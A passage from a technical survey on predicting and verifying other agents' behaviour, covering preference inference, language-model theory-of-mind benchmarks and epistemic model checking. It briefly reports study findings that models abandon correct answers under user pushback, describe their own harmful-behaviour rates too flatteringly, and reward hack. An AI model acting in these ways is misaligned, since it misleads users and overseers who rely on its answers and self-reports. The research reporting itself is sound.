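- Waiting is worth 1 point more to B than entering, and B chooses carefully (β = 1.39).
- Waiting is worth 2 points more to B than entering, and B chooses carelessly (β = 0.69).

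Both descriptions make B four times as likely to wait as to enter, because only the product of the two numbers matters. As long as nothing else changes, they predict B's behaviour equally well, so A cannot tell from a log of ordinary days which one is right. Suppose B is then late for the first time, and this lowers the value of waiting by 1.5 points. The careful B now prefers to enter and waits only 33% of the time, while the careless B still prefers to wait and does so 59% of the time.

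Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe an agent as a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, an agent that wants to reach the loading bay and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid the bay and plans as badly as possible.

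Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails too. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs. The empty explanations, such as "B wants nothing and just does this", are among the simplest, and a realistic account of an agent's biases is probably much more complicated.

This is perhaps less of a problem for A than it first appears. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so all their pairs always give the same behaviour. A only wants to know whether B will enter the corridor, and for that it doesn't matter which pair is true. It would matter if A wanted to help B. It would also matter if B's manufacturer installed a better planner, because a B that had wanted to avoid the bay all along would then start avoiding it.

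More seriously for a checking agent, its log covers only some situations. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If B avoids the corridor because it believes the corridor is closed, and A's model doesn't represent beliefs, A will conclude that B dislikes the corridor. A's prediction that B will avoid the corridor holds until B learns that it is open.

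*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's past behaviour may not be enough to predict its choices in a new setting, even when the agent is perfectly rational, its goal is known, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where it was observed. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two different sets of beliefs fit all the observations, but they lead to opposite choices if every patient takes a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one level. Under the first set, the AI expects treatment 1 to succeed 80% of the time and treatment 0 to succeed 20% of the time, so it chooses treatment 1. Under the second, it expects 40% and 80%, so it chooses treatment 0.

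Observation still narrows the possibilities. In this example, the advantage the AI sees in treatment 1 could in principle lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but the data restrict it to between −0.4 and 0.8. An observer can rule out a choice when the whole range falls on one side of zero, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact test for this. The test is easier to pass when the new condition was already common in the old data. If the agent learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, the range returns to its full width and the observer can't rule out any choice.

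### Assumptions and experiments

One reply is to add assumptions that the log cannot confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and how foolish they are being, and that these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and think that a few might be enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour leaves part of the reward open even when an agent's planning is fully understood, and that researchers settle it by fixing some of the reward in advance. A could assume that B chooses as carefully as other robots of its make, which would let it choose between the two descriptions of the robot at the entrance. ToMnet relies on the unstated assumption that a new agent resembles the ones in its training set.

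A can also collect better data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if an observer watches an agent in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to results, what it learns will carry over to new environments, even if it never identifies the reward exactly. Bellot and colleagues likewise find that data from several experimental settings narrow their ranges. In the corridor, A could watch B on days when B is late and see whether it waits closer to 33% or 59% of the time. (A later section covers how many days this would take.) But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if nothing is known about how rational the agent is, even observing it in many tasks may not reveal what it wants. Some experiments are also unavailable, such as draining B's battery, or too dangerous, such as waiting in the corridor to see whether a late B drives in.

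A doesn't always need to know which description is right. It can keep every description that fits the log and check the property in each. If A requires a late B to wait at least 30% of the time, both descriptions pass. If it requires 50%, only the careless B passes, so A would have to find out which description is right before driving in.

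## How well language models predict other agents

ROTE and *AutoToM* use a language model to help build a model of another agent. Many agents now run on language models, and such an agent may never build a separate model of B. What it has learned about B is stored somewhere in its network and shows only in what it writes or does. To check anything about B, it needs beliefs about B that are accurate and guide its actions.

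In a 2025 position paper, Riemer and colleagues separated these two requirements. Literal theory of mind is the ability to state what another agent believes or wants when asked, and functional theory of mind is the ability to act well in light of it. Robot A shows literal theory of mind if it correctly answers that B thinks the corridor is free, and functional theory of mind if it then stays out of B's way. Most theory of mind tests for language models resemble the Sally and Ann test and measure only the literal kind. Weakness in the functional kind causes trouble in practice. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists deficient theory of mind among six main ways in which an organisation's teams of agents can fail.

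### Stating a belief and acting on it

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks. A small team of agents works in a simulated house. Each agent knows things the others don't, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. The team succeeds if the house ends up in the required state, and afterwards the agents answer questions about what their teammates know. Juneja and colleagues discarded any task the agents failed even with all the information shared, so that the remaining failures would not come from trouble moving around or handling objects.

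Seven models attempted each task three times: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, o3, Gemini-Pro, Gemini-Flash, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2. On the hard set, the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average but succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. No model completed any task on all three runs, which is unsurprising given the low success rates. Even the best model, which succeeded 8% of the time, would complete only about one task in 1,750 three times in a row if the runs were independent.

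The gap between acting and answering belief questions also depends on how the tasks were written. A coding agent wrote them from examples, and recent models had failed 90% of the examples for the hard set and 80% of those for the standard set. On the standard set, Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. Either ability can therefore exceed the other, and the hard set alone exaggerates how far action lags behind.

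Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and found that 37 came from agents mishandling what their teammates knew or could do. In one episode, an agent opened a fridge and never told the teammates who needed to know. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to act in a room the partner could not enter.

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-6.1 Sol and three sizes of Qwen3.5. In its scheduling task, a model reads a whole story and then plans as each character would. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora all say they are free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. Ben then tells only Ana that he can't make 14:00, and Cora tells only Ana that she can't make 15:00. If each proposes the earliest time that seems to work, Ana should say 16:00, Ben 15:00 and Cora 14:00, although only 16:00 suits everyone. The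 full tasks have five characters, five meetings and sixteen time slots.

On 91 of these stories, Claude Opus 5.5 identified every character's beliefs correctly (455 out of 455), but only 68% of its plans were the best available given those beliefs. Much of this gap is probably due to difficulty with scheduling, rather than to having literal but not functional theory of mind. When Yin and colleagues supplied the correct beliefs in symbolic form, Claude's score on a comparable set rose only from 69% to 84%. A planner that used the true calendars and ignored everyone's beliefs would have been right in 96% of cases. Only 19 cases required the character's point of view. Gemini solved all 19, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 10 each.

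Their second task, in which a model directs helpers around a house, shows the gap more clearly, at least for small models. When told what the helpers believed, the smallest Qwen model correctly answered all 218 questions about where a helper would look for an object. When it had to run the house with the same kind of information, it completed 8 of 40 tasks. Claude, Gemini and GPT completed between 37 and 40, whether or not they were told the helpers' beliefs. Using correct information about beliefs takes very little intelligence in this house, since a fixed script that worked from the helpers' beliefs completed 42 of 43 tasks. A script that worked from where things really were completed 13.

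### Mistaking one's own view for the other agent's

Language models find it harder to predict another agent correctly when that agent knows less than they do. The household task included 2,852 questions about where a person thinks an object is. The table gives the percentage each model answered correctly when the person's belief was up to date, missing or out of date.

| Model | Up to date | Person has no idea | Out of date |
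|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92 | 99 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 48 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80 | 46 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59 | 73 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54 | 52 | 9 |

The last column covers Sally's situation, which is also B's when B drives into an occupied corridor because it still believes the corridor is free. The large differences in the table are probably real, but the small ones mean little because Yin and colleagues ran each test only once and many of the questions come from the same 43 tasks.

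In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness with a game about Schelling points, which are choices that stand out enough for people to converge on them without communicating. Two players, each with a profession, must pick the same word from a list of four, and both are told who knows what. Suppose one is a nurse and the other a gardener, and the words are "syringe", "spade", "gloves" and "house". If both know both professions, the natural choice is "gloves", which suits either. If only the nurse knows both, the nurse should pick "spade", since the gardener has no reason to think of anything else. If neither knows the other's profession, "house" is the only neutral choice.

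Fourteen models played 90 games each: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and twelve open-weight models with up to 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two versions. Most of the others made it only 20–30% of the time in the second, usually because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew.

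Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores may be inflated because it wrote the word lists and, like the other models, seems to have played with a copy of itself, which would share its associations. But these advantages wouldn't explain why it did so much worse when the only change was in who knew what.

In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agents' own preferences made it harder for them to predict what the other side wanted. Agents from two unnamed model families held 160 negotiations over five issues. Each side had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it, and on one issue both sides wanted the same outcome. The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but 76.6% of the deals missed the outcome both sides wanted on that issue. A deal picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on that issue.

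Li and colleagues then gave a model fixed transcripts of the negotiations and asked it to infer each negotiator's preferences. It identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They also gave the transcripts to an outside reader with its own private points table. The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's and 51.6% when its table was the inverse. The partner was the same in both cases, so the 15-point difference must come from the reader's own table. The danger of simulating B with one's own reasoning is that A may attribute its own preferences to B and be right only when the two happen to agree.

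The model's stated confidence was almost as high for these errors, averaging 0.520 when it got the top priority wrong and 0.537 when it got it right. Li and colleagues also found that agents correctly predicted what their partners believed about them 72.5% of the time, even though those beliefs were often false. They conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than their partners' thinking. However, one model answered all 2,880 questions, so some of that agreement may arise because it read the same transcript the same way twice.

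### Predicting the next move

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction more directly, using real counselling and persuasion dialogues. Fourteen models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, first inferred a speaker's beliefs, desires and other mental states from the dialogue. Then, given only a list of those states, they picked the true continuation from four options. Most models scored 80% or more on the first task and around 25% or less on the second, no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83% on the second, and a domain expert got all 20 items in a sample right.

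This second task is unusual because people don't normally predict a conversation without having heard any of it. Yadav and colleagues removed the dialogue to stop models from matching topics instead of reasoning about minds. They also had most models answer immediately but let reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Pro think first, which may explain some of Gemini 3 Pro's lead.

The most encouraging result comes from repeated games. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had GPT-5, a DeepSeek model and human volunteers play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 outscored people at every level, and it did better as its opponents reasoned more deeply, while people did slightly worse. In a second game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect,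 GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 shirked on 95% of rounds until the researchers prompted it to predict the employer's choice first. This raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8 points and brought it level with people.

GPT-4.1 could evidently use a prediction about its opponent, but it didn't make one unless prompted. These opponents were easier to model than most because each followed a fixed rule and gave feedback after every round, for 40 rounds in rock-paper-scissors and 150 in the inspection game. Robot A cannot learn to predict robot B through dozens of rounds of trial and error if the errors are collisions.

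### Predicting other AI systems

If B can talk, the simplest approach is to ask it what it will do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well such answers predict behaviour. They measured how models behaved in nine evaluations on topics including bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They compared several ways of predicting which situations would produce more of the behaviour. In the table, 1 means a perfect correlation and 0 means none.

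| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, having seen the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, having seen the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, having seen the items | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

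So a model's description of itself is mostly a description of AI systems in general. It is also flattering, since models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Giving a model its own past results raised the first correlation to 0.19, but a different model given the same results reached 0.28. The twelve model versions tested included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

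For A, this suggests that records of similar robots are more useful for predicting B than B's assurances. But the figure of 0.53 covers large differences between tests. Other models' behaviour predicted reward hacking (gaining a high score by a shortcut the task's designers didn't intend) with a correlation of 0.89. On one of two tests of whether agents keep to a set policy, the correlation was −0.09, and no method exceeded 0.24. Models differed most from each other on these policy tests, which involve the same kind of rule as "never enter while another robot is inside".

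A may predict B better by combining a few observations of B with records of other agents. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this in games where agents bargained over a sum of money or negotiated a price. The predictor learned from games between 13 language models and was then tested on 91 agents that students had built for a competition. These agents all used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but had different prompts and control rules, which the predictor could not see.

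A small language model reads the game so far. The method discards the model's answer and feeds its internal activations to a separate statistical model, along with the offers, the dialogue and up to 16 earlier games by the same agent. The statistical model then predicts whether the agent will accept an offer. Shapira and colleagues scored it by how often it ranked an accepted offer above a rejected one, a measure on which guessing would score 0.5.

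| Game | Best version, no earlier games | Best version, 16 earlier games | Gemini 2.5 Flash asked directly, 16 earlier games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Negotiation | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

A handful of games clearly improves prediction, particularly in bargaining. The comparison with direct prompting is less informative, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model and a newer one might close the gap. The method gives A a probability for one decision at a time, so A would have to query it in every state of a small game to build a Markov chain that a model checker could search. Scores like 0.85 mostly reflect typical decisions, so they are weak evidence of how B would behave in a rare situation, such as when its battery is low.

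### Testing stated beliefs with a solver

If a language model's beliefs about B are unreliable, A might at least check them for contradictions before relying on them, as the agents mentioned earlier do with the solver Clingo. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, three of these agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. When an agent's beliefs conflict, the system looks for the smallest group of statements that cannot all be true, and the agent gets up to three attempts to make its beliefs consistent.

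If the translation into logic is correct, a contradiction proves that at least one of A's beliefs is false. If there is no contradiction, the beliefs could all be true together, but some may still be false. For example, a full ranking of a partner's priorities is consistent, but the model in Li and colleagues' study ranked the wrong priority first about half the time.

The system checks even less of what an agent believes about other agents. Each agent writes its expectations about the others in a separate section, and Clingo checks them only if the agent also includes them in its beliefs about the world. Vague wording can also be lost when statements are translated for Clingo. The house tasks showed that an agent may not act on its statements even when they are true and consistent.

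GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in every set-up. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved when it wrote down both kinds of belief, but Llama 3.1 8B did best when it wrote down only beliefs about others. The other two models were GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so all five date from 2024 or earlier. Whenever agents wrote down beliefs about the world, the solver checked them, so the experiment can't show whether the solver itself helped.

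### Two readings of the results

On a pessimistic reading, language models have a good general model of how agents behave but only a weak model of any particular agent. They fill the gaps with their own knowledge or preferences, or with the traits of a generic AI assistant. The negotiation study, the word game and the work on self-description all fit this reading, though they have little else in common.

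These may mostly be failures of older and smaller models. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at the forecasting task that most of the others failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same in two of the three word games, and GPT-5 outplayed people. This explanation seems to fit the evidence on attributing beliefs better. The newest models in any of these studies are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and later ones may well do better again. But newer models do not always do better, since Claude Opus 5.5 missed over a third of the out-of-date beliefs that Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly got right. Models' predictions of their own behaviour also show less sign of progress.

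Even the best of these scores is low for verification. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14 of 247 out-of-date beliefs wrong, or about one in 18. If A makes such a mistake about B at the corridor entrance, it will check a model that starts in the wrong state, and the check will not reveal the error. A can avoid adding planning mistakes by using the language model only to describe what B believes and wants, and an ordinary program to work out what follows. The script that completed 42 of 43 household tasks worked in much the same way, though it started from beliefs that were already correct.

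## Model checking what agents believe and intend

A model checker could work out what follows from B's beliefs and wants, as long as it can handle statements about beliefs. The corridor property G¬(*a* ∧ *b*) is only about where the robots are. A might also want to check that B never enters while B believes A is inside. That requires a model that records what B believes in each state, and a definition of "B believes that *p*" that a program can apply.

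### Belief as a set of possible worlds

Epistemic logic supplies the definition. A model consists of a set of worlds, the facts that hold in each, and arrows for each agent that lead from a world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing*, gives the standard rule, which can be written with Bel<sub>*i*</sub> for "agent *i* believes that":

Bel<sub>*i*</sub>φ is true at world *w* if φ is true at every world that *i*'s arrows from *w* lead to.

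The arrows from *w* need not lead back to *w*, so the agent may consider only worlds that differ from the actual one, and its beliefs can be false. If every world has an arrow to itself, the agent never rules out the actual world, and whatever it believes is true. Bolander follows the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in treating this as the only difference between belief and knowledge. Each agent also needs at least one arrow from every world. Without one, it would believe every statement, including contradictions, because it would consider no world where a statement is false.

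To evaluate "A believes that B believes *p*", the program follows A's arrows and then B's. If A knows that B knows *p*, then *p* is true and A knows it. The corresponding rule for belief, Bel<sub>A</sub>Bel<sub>B</sub>φ → Bel<sub>A</sub>φ, fails when A thinks B is wrong. Bolander also considers the reverse rule, Bel<sub>A</sub>φ → Bel<sub>A</sub>Bel<sub>B</sub>φ, under which A attributes all its own beliefs to B. An agent that obeys either rule cannot attribute a false belief to B without contradicting itself. Many language models mistakenly followed something like the reverse rule with out-of-date beliefs.

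Under this definition, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, because if *p* and "*p* implies *q*" hold in every world it considers possible, so does *q*. This is an idealisation that real programs fall short of.

### Sally and Anne in two worlds

Let *t* stand for "the marble is in the basket" and *x* for "the marble is in the box". Before Anne touches the marble, Bolander's model has one world, in which *t* is true. Sally and Anne each have an arrow from this world to itself, so both believe *t*.

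Anne then moves the marble while Sally is out. Dynamic epistemic logic, a version of epistemic logic that also describes events, represents this with two events: *e*<sub>0</sub>, in which the marble goes from the basket to the box, and *e*<sub>1</sub>, in which nothing happens. The real event is *e*<sub>0</sub>, and Anne knows this, so her arrow from *e*<sub>0</sub> leads back to it. Sally's arrow from *e*<sub>0</sub> leads to *e*<sub>1</sub> because she thinks nothing has happened. Both agents' arrows from *e*<sub>1</sub> lead back to *e*<sub>1</sub>.

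To update the model, the program pairs each old world with each event that could occur in it. Each pair is a new world, so an old world in which two events could occur becomes two new worlds. An agent has an arrow from one new world to another if it has an arrow between their old worlds and an arrow between their events.

| World | Marble | Sally considers possible | Anne considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
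| *u* (actual) | box | *v* | *u* |
| *v* | basket | *v* | *v* |

To check whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket, the program starts at *u* and follows Sally's arrows. There is only one, and it leads to *v*, where the program finds that *t* is true. Since Sally considers no other world possible, Bel<sub>Sally</sub>*t* is true at *u*, although *t* is false there.

The nested check reuses this result. Anne's only arrow from *u* leads back to *u*, where Bel<sub>Sally</sub>*t* is true, so Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. Sally also believes that Anne believes the marble is there, because Sally's arrow from *u* leads to *v*, where Anne believes *t*.

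The check is trivial once the model exists. The difficult part was deciding that Sally's arrow from *e*<sub>0</sub> should lead to *e*<sub>1</sub>, which requires knowing that she could not see the move. Bolander wants a robot to be able to build the model from the story alone. He finds this first version not entirely satisfactory and adds propositions about what each agent can observe. Robot A would likewise need to know whether B's sensor was pointing at the corridor when A drove in.

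Each event that some agent might have missed can double the number of worlds in such a model, so ten such events can turn one world into 1,024. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (Gattinger, 2019) avoids listing the worlds by describing them with logical formulas, and uses the Sally and Anne story as an example. For the two worlds above, one formula would encode that the marble is in exactly one of the two places, and another that Sally considers only basket worlds possible. "Sally believes *t*" then becomes "*t* is true in every case that satisfies both formulas", which can be checked with ordinary propositional logic.

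### Adding time

Dynamic epistemic logic tracks beliefs from one event to the next, but as Gattinger points out, it has no operators for time, so it cannot express that B *always* believes something. Interpreted systems are a common way to combine knowledge with time, and *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of trust on them. In such a system, each agent has a local state containing all its information. A global state combines the local states of all the agents and their environment, and the agents' actions move the system from one global state to the next. An agent knows whatever is true in every reachable global state where its local state is the same as its current one.

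The formula G(*enter* → K<sub>B</sub>¬*a*) means that B drives in only when it knows that A is not in the corridor. Suppose B's local state is its latest sensor reading, either "free" or "occupied", and B drives in whenever the reading is "free". If the sensor is perfect and updates continuously, the reading is never "free" while A is inside, so the formula holds. If A can drive in after B has looked, the reading is "free" in some reachable state where A is inside. B then never knows that the corridor is free, even when it is, and the formula fails.

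However, an interpreted system can represent only knowledge. The actual situation is always among those that match an agent's local state, so the agent can be uncertain but never mistaken. To model a B that drives in because of a false belief, or an A that is wrong about B, the checker needs a separate representation of what each agent thinks is happening.

### A's picture of B as a separate process

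*Model checking multiagent systems* (Benerecetti, Giunchiglia and Serafini, 1998) extended ordinary model checking to agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. *A Logic of Belief and a Model Checking Algorithm for Security Protocols* (Benerecetti, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2000) developed the method further for beliefs. Agent A's representation of agent B is itself a process with states and transitions, so a checker can search it like any other model.

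The processes are arranged in "views". The top view belongs to an outside observer, such as the designer, who sees the whole system. View A and view B, below it, represent the beliefs of A and B. View AB, below view A, is B as A pictures it. View ABA is A as A thinks B pictures it, and so on to any depth. The views nest like the levels of an I-POMDP, but they contain no probabilities, and the process in a view can be any finite machine, so A can picture a B that makes irrational choices.

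Within a view, the checker treats "B believes *p*" as a label that is true or false in each state, and it checks properties over time in the usual way. To find out whether the label is true, it checks *p* in the view below. An agent could have infinitely many beliefs about B, which a finite machine cannot store, so the designer chooses a finite set of explicit beliefs to store in the states. The checker works out the others, called implicit beliefs.

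Suppose view AB has three states. In Waiting, B is at the entrance and thinks the corridor is occupied. B may stay there or move to Ready, where it thinks the corridor is free. From Ready it always moves to Inside, where it remains. A is about to drive in and wants to know whether B will still be outside a moment later. The checker finds every state of view AB that fits A's explicit beliefs about B, and tests whether B is always outside one step after those states.

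| A's explicit beliefs about B | States of view AB that fit | Does A believe B will still be outside? |
|---|---|---|
| B is at the entrance and thinks the corridor is occupied | Waiting | yes |
| B is at the entrance and thinks the corridor is free | Ready | no |
| B is at the entrance | Waiting, Ready | no |

In the second case, A believes that B will go in. In the third, A has no belief either way, because B would stay outside from one state but not from the other. The checker labels A's current state with the answer. It can then check properties such as "A never drives in unless it believes B will still be outside".

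For a longer formula, the algorithm first goes down through the views until it reaches one with no more implicit beliefs to work out. It then comes back up, labelling the states in each view and running a standard model checker on them. Benerecetti and colleagues used NuSMV without changing it. The process always ends because a formula contains only finitely many nested beliefs.

With two agents that can also have beliefs about themselves, nesting to depth three takes 15 views (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). Benerecetti and colleagues reduce this by letting one process serve several views. In their example, the CCITT X.509 protocol, two parties exchange three signed messages. One property to check is whether, at the end, A believes that B recently sent certain data. They need only three views for any depth of nesting, because view AB uses the same process as view B. They justify sharing the process by noting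 that the protocol is public and assuming that honest parties follow it.

Of the methods in this section, this one is closest to A's position because it keeps A's picture of B separate from B. But in the protocol the two are identical by assumption, while in the corridor A needs to find out whether they match. Suppose view B includes the low-battery routine and view AB does not. A designer who has both views can check "B waits while A is inside" in each, and will find that it holds in view AB and fails in view B. A has only view AB, so it cannot make this comparison. The method guarantees that A believes something about B exactly when it holds throughout the matching states of view AB, which Benerecetti and colleagues describe as having correct beliefs. However, this makes A's beliefs match A's picture of B, and that picture may be wrong.

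### Three tools and one verified example

The main tools differ in what they take as input and in what their properties can mention.

| Tool | Input | Properties can mention | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MABLE | Agents written in a language similar to C | Beliefs, desires and intentions, including nested ones | Nothing outside the model can supply input |
| Agent Java PathFinder | The BDI agent program itself | Beliefs, goals, intentions, actions and perceptions | No nested beliefs, and slow |
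| MCMAS | An interpreted system written in a language called ISPL | Knowledge, time and what agents can achieve by strategy | Someone must write a separate model of the agents |

In *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006) designed MABLE so that agents store their beliefs, desires and intentions as nested sets of facts. To decide whether agent 2 believes that agent 1 believes *p*, the program finds the set within agent 2's beliefs that describes agent 1's beliefs and checks whether it contains *p*. An agent learns the value of a global variable by observing it. If another agent later changes the value, the first agent keeps its old belief until it observes the variable again, so Sally's mistake could arise in MABLE without anyone programming it explicitly. MABLE translates the agents and the claims about them into the input language of Spin, a widely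 used model checker.

Dennis and colleagues used Agent Java PathFinder to explore the executions of an agent's own program. The tool also accepts systems whose agents are written in different BDI languages. The properties it checks can state that B believes the corridor is free, but not that B believes A believes it. Dennis, Fisher and Webster add in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that these properties also cannot contain a temporal operator inside a belief, which rules out "B believes that A will eventually leave".

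MCMAS requires a description of each agent's local states, possible actions, rules for choosing among them, and state changes. It grew out of Raimondi and Lomuscio's *Towards symbolic model checking for multi-agent systems via OBDD's*, which translates interpreted systems into compact logical formulas. MCMAS can also check whether B has a strategy that will get it to the loading bay whatever A does.

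*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes two robots that clear rubbish from a 5 × 5 grid, notionally on Mars. One robot searches for two randomly placed pieces and carries them to the other, which burns them. Agent Java PathFinder verified that the first robot would at some time both intend to continue checking the grid squares and believe that it was checking them. This took 9 hours and explored 23,655 states. In earlier work on the same scenario, another model checker, Spin, had explored 333,413 states in 65 seconds.

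Spin therefore covered about 5,000 states a second and Agent Java PathFinder fewer than one. The runs were years apart, so the comparison is rough, but the difference arises mainly because each step in Agent Java PathFinder executes many instructions of the actual program, while Spin works on a translation of it.

To make that translation finite, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, limit how many beliefs, pending events, intentions and messages an agent can have at once. If an agent exceeds a limit, the check stops with an error, so a limit that is too low does not produce a false assurance. Dennis, Fisher and Webster combine the two approaches by having Agent Java PathFinder build a model from the program once and export it to other checkers. Building the model is still slow, but the same model can be used to check many properties. They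 can also export it to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate, for example, how likely a robot is to drop a table leg while handing it to a person.

### Right choices from wrong beliefs

A belief operator makes it possible to state precisely the earlier proposal to verify only an agent's choices given its beliefs. Dennis and colleagues replace G¬*bad* with G Bel¬*bad*, and F *good* with F Bel *good*. The first new formula is stricter than their description of it ("the agent never believes that something bad happens"), because it requires the agent to always believe that nothing bad is happening. A robot B with no information about the corridor would satisfy the description but not the formula.

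The check then forms one part of a longer argument. Let *o* stand for "the corridor is occupied" and *enter* for "B drives in".

- Checked: G(*enter* → ¬Bel<sub>B</sub>*o*). B never drives in while it believes the corridor is occupied.
- Assumed: G(*a* → Bel<sub>B</sub>*o*). Whenever A is inside, B believes the corridor is occupied.
- Conclusion: G¬(*enter* ∧ *a*). B never drives in while A is inside.

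A designer can establish the first statement from B's program alone, though this can be a lot of work, since ten yes-or-no sensor readings give 1,024 combinations to test at each step. The second statement is about B's sensor and how B interprets it. If the sensor sometimes misses A, this statement is false and the conclusion no longer follows.

Dennis and colleagues prefer this separation because users may never see the assumptions built into a detailed model of the real world. It also lets them check each agent on its own and combine the results by logical proof, which avoids searching the combined states of all the agents. For robot A, the separation splits one hard question into two. A proof about B's program would support the first statement, and tests of B's sensor would support the second.

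### Why the cost grows

If a model lists all its worlds, checking a belief formula takes little computation. The program evaluates each part of the formula at each world, so the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the length of the formula times the size of the model.

Model checking takes more computation with richer logics. *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (La Torre and Parlato, 2020) shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete when formulas combine beliefs, desires and intentions with operators for different possible futures. A computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, but it is as hard as any problem solvable within that limit. The known algorithms can take exponential time. The problem remains PSPACE-hard even with a simpler set of temporal operators.

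*On Verifying Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) reached the same result for a logic in which agents rule out worlds that do not fit what they observe. In its example, a driver works out whether she is in France from the order in which the traffic lights change. The problem is easier when the formula names particular sequences of observations, and such formulas are enough to check whether a given plan will lead to the desired knowledge. A's log of B is also a particular sequence, so A may need only the easier version. For some other logics of belief and trust, no algorithm works in every case, as a later section explains.

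The number of states is usually the more immediate obstacle. It multiplies with each added robot, and recording beliefs makes it grow even faster. If each robot holds one yes-or-no belief about each of the others, two robots have 2 beliefs and 4 possible combinations. Three robots have 6 beliefs and 64 combinations, and five have 20 beliefs and 1,048,576 combinations, not counting the robots' positions. Many combinations may never occur, but Dennis and colleagues found exponential growth in practice when they added agents to simulated auctions and task negotiations.

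Nested views are less of a problem here because the checker handles them one at a time, so a process for A's picture of B adds states to the total without multiplying it. The top view still has to represent the whole system. Compact encodings help with this, and Cimatti (2001) reports promising results from a prototype that uses them, NuMAS, in *Symbolic model checking for multi-agent systems*. Researchers are still testing alternatives, as in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025).

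### Who has the inputs

All three tools require whoever runs the check to describe the internal workings of every agent. MABLE needs the code of all the agents, Agent Java PathFinder needs B's program, and MCMAS needs B's local states and its rules for choosing actions. The system's designer has this information, but agent A does not.

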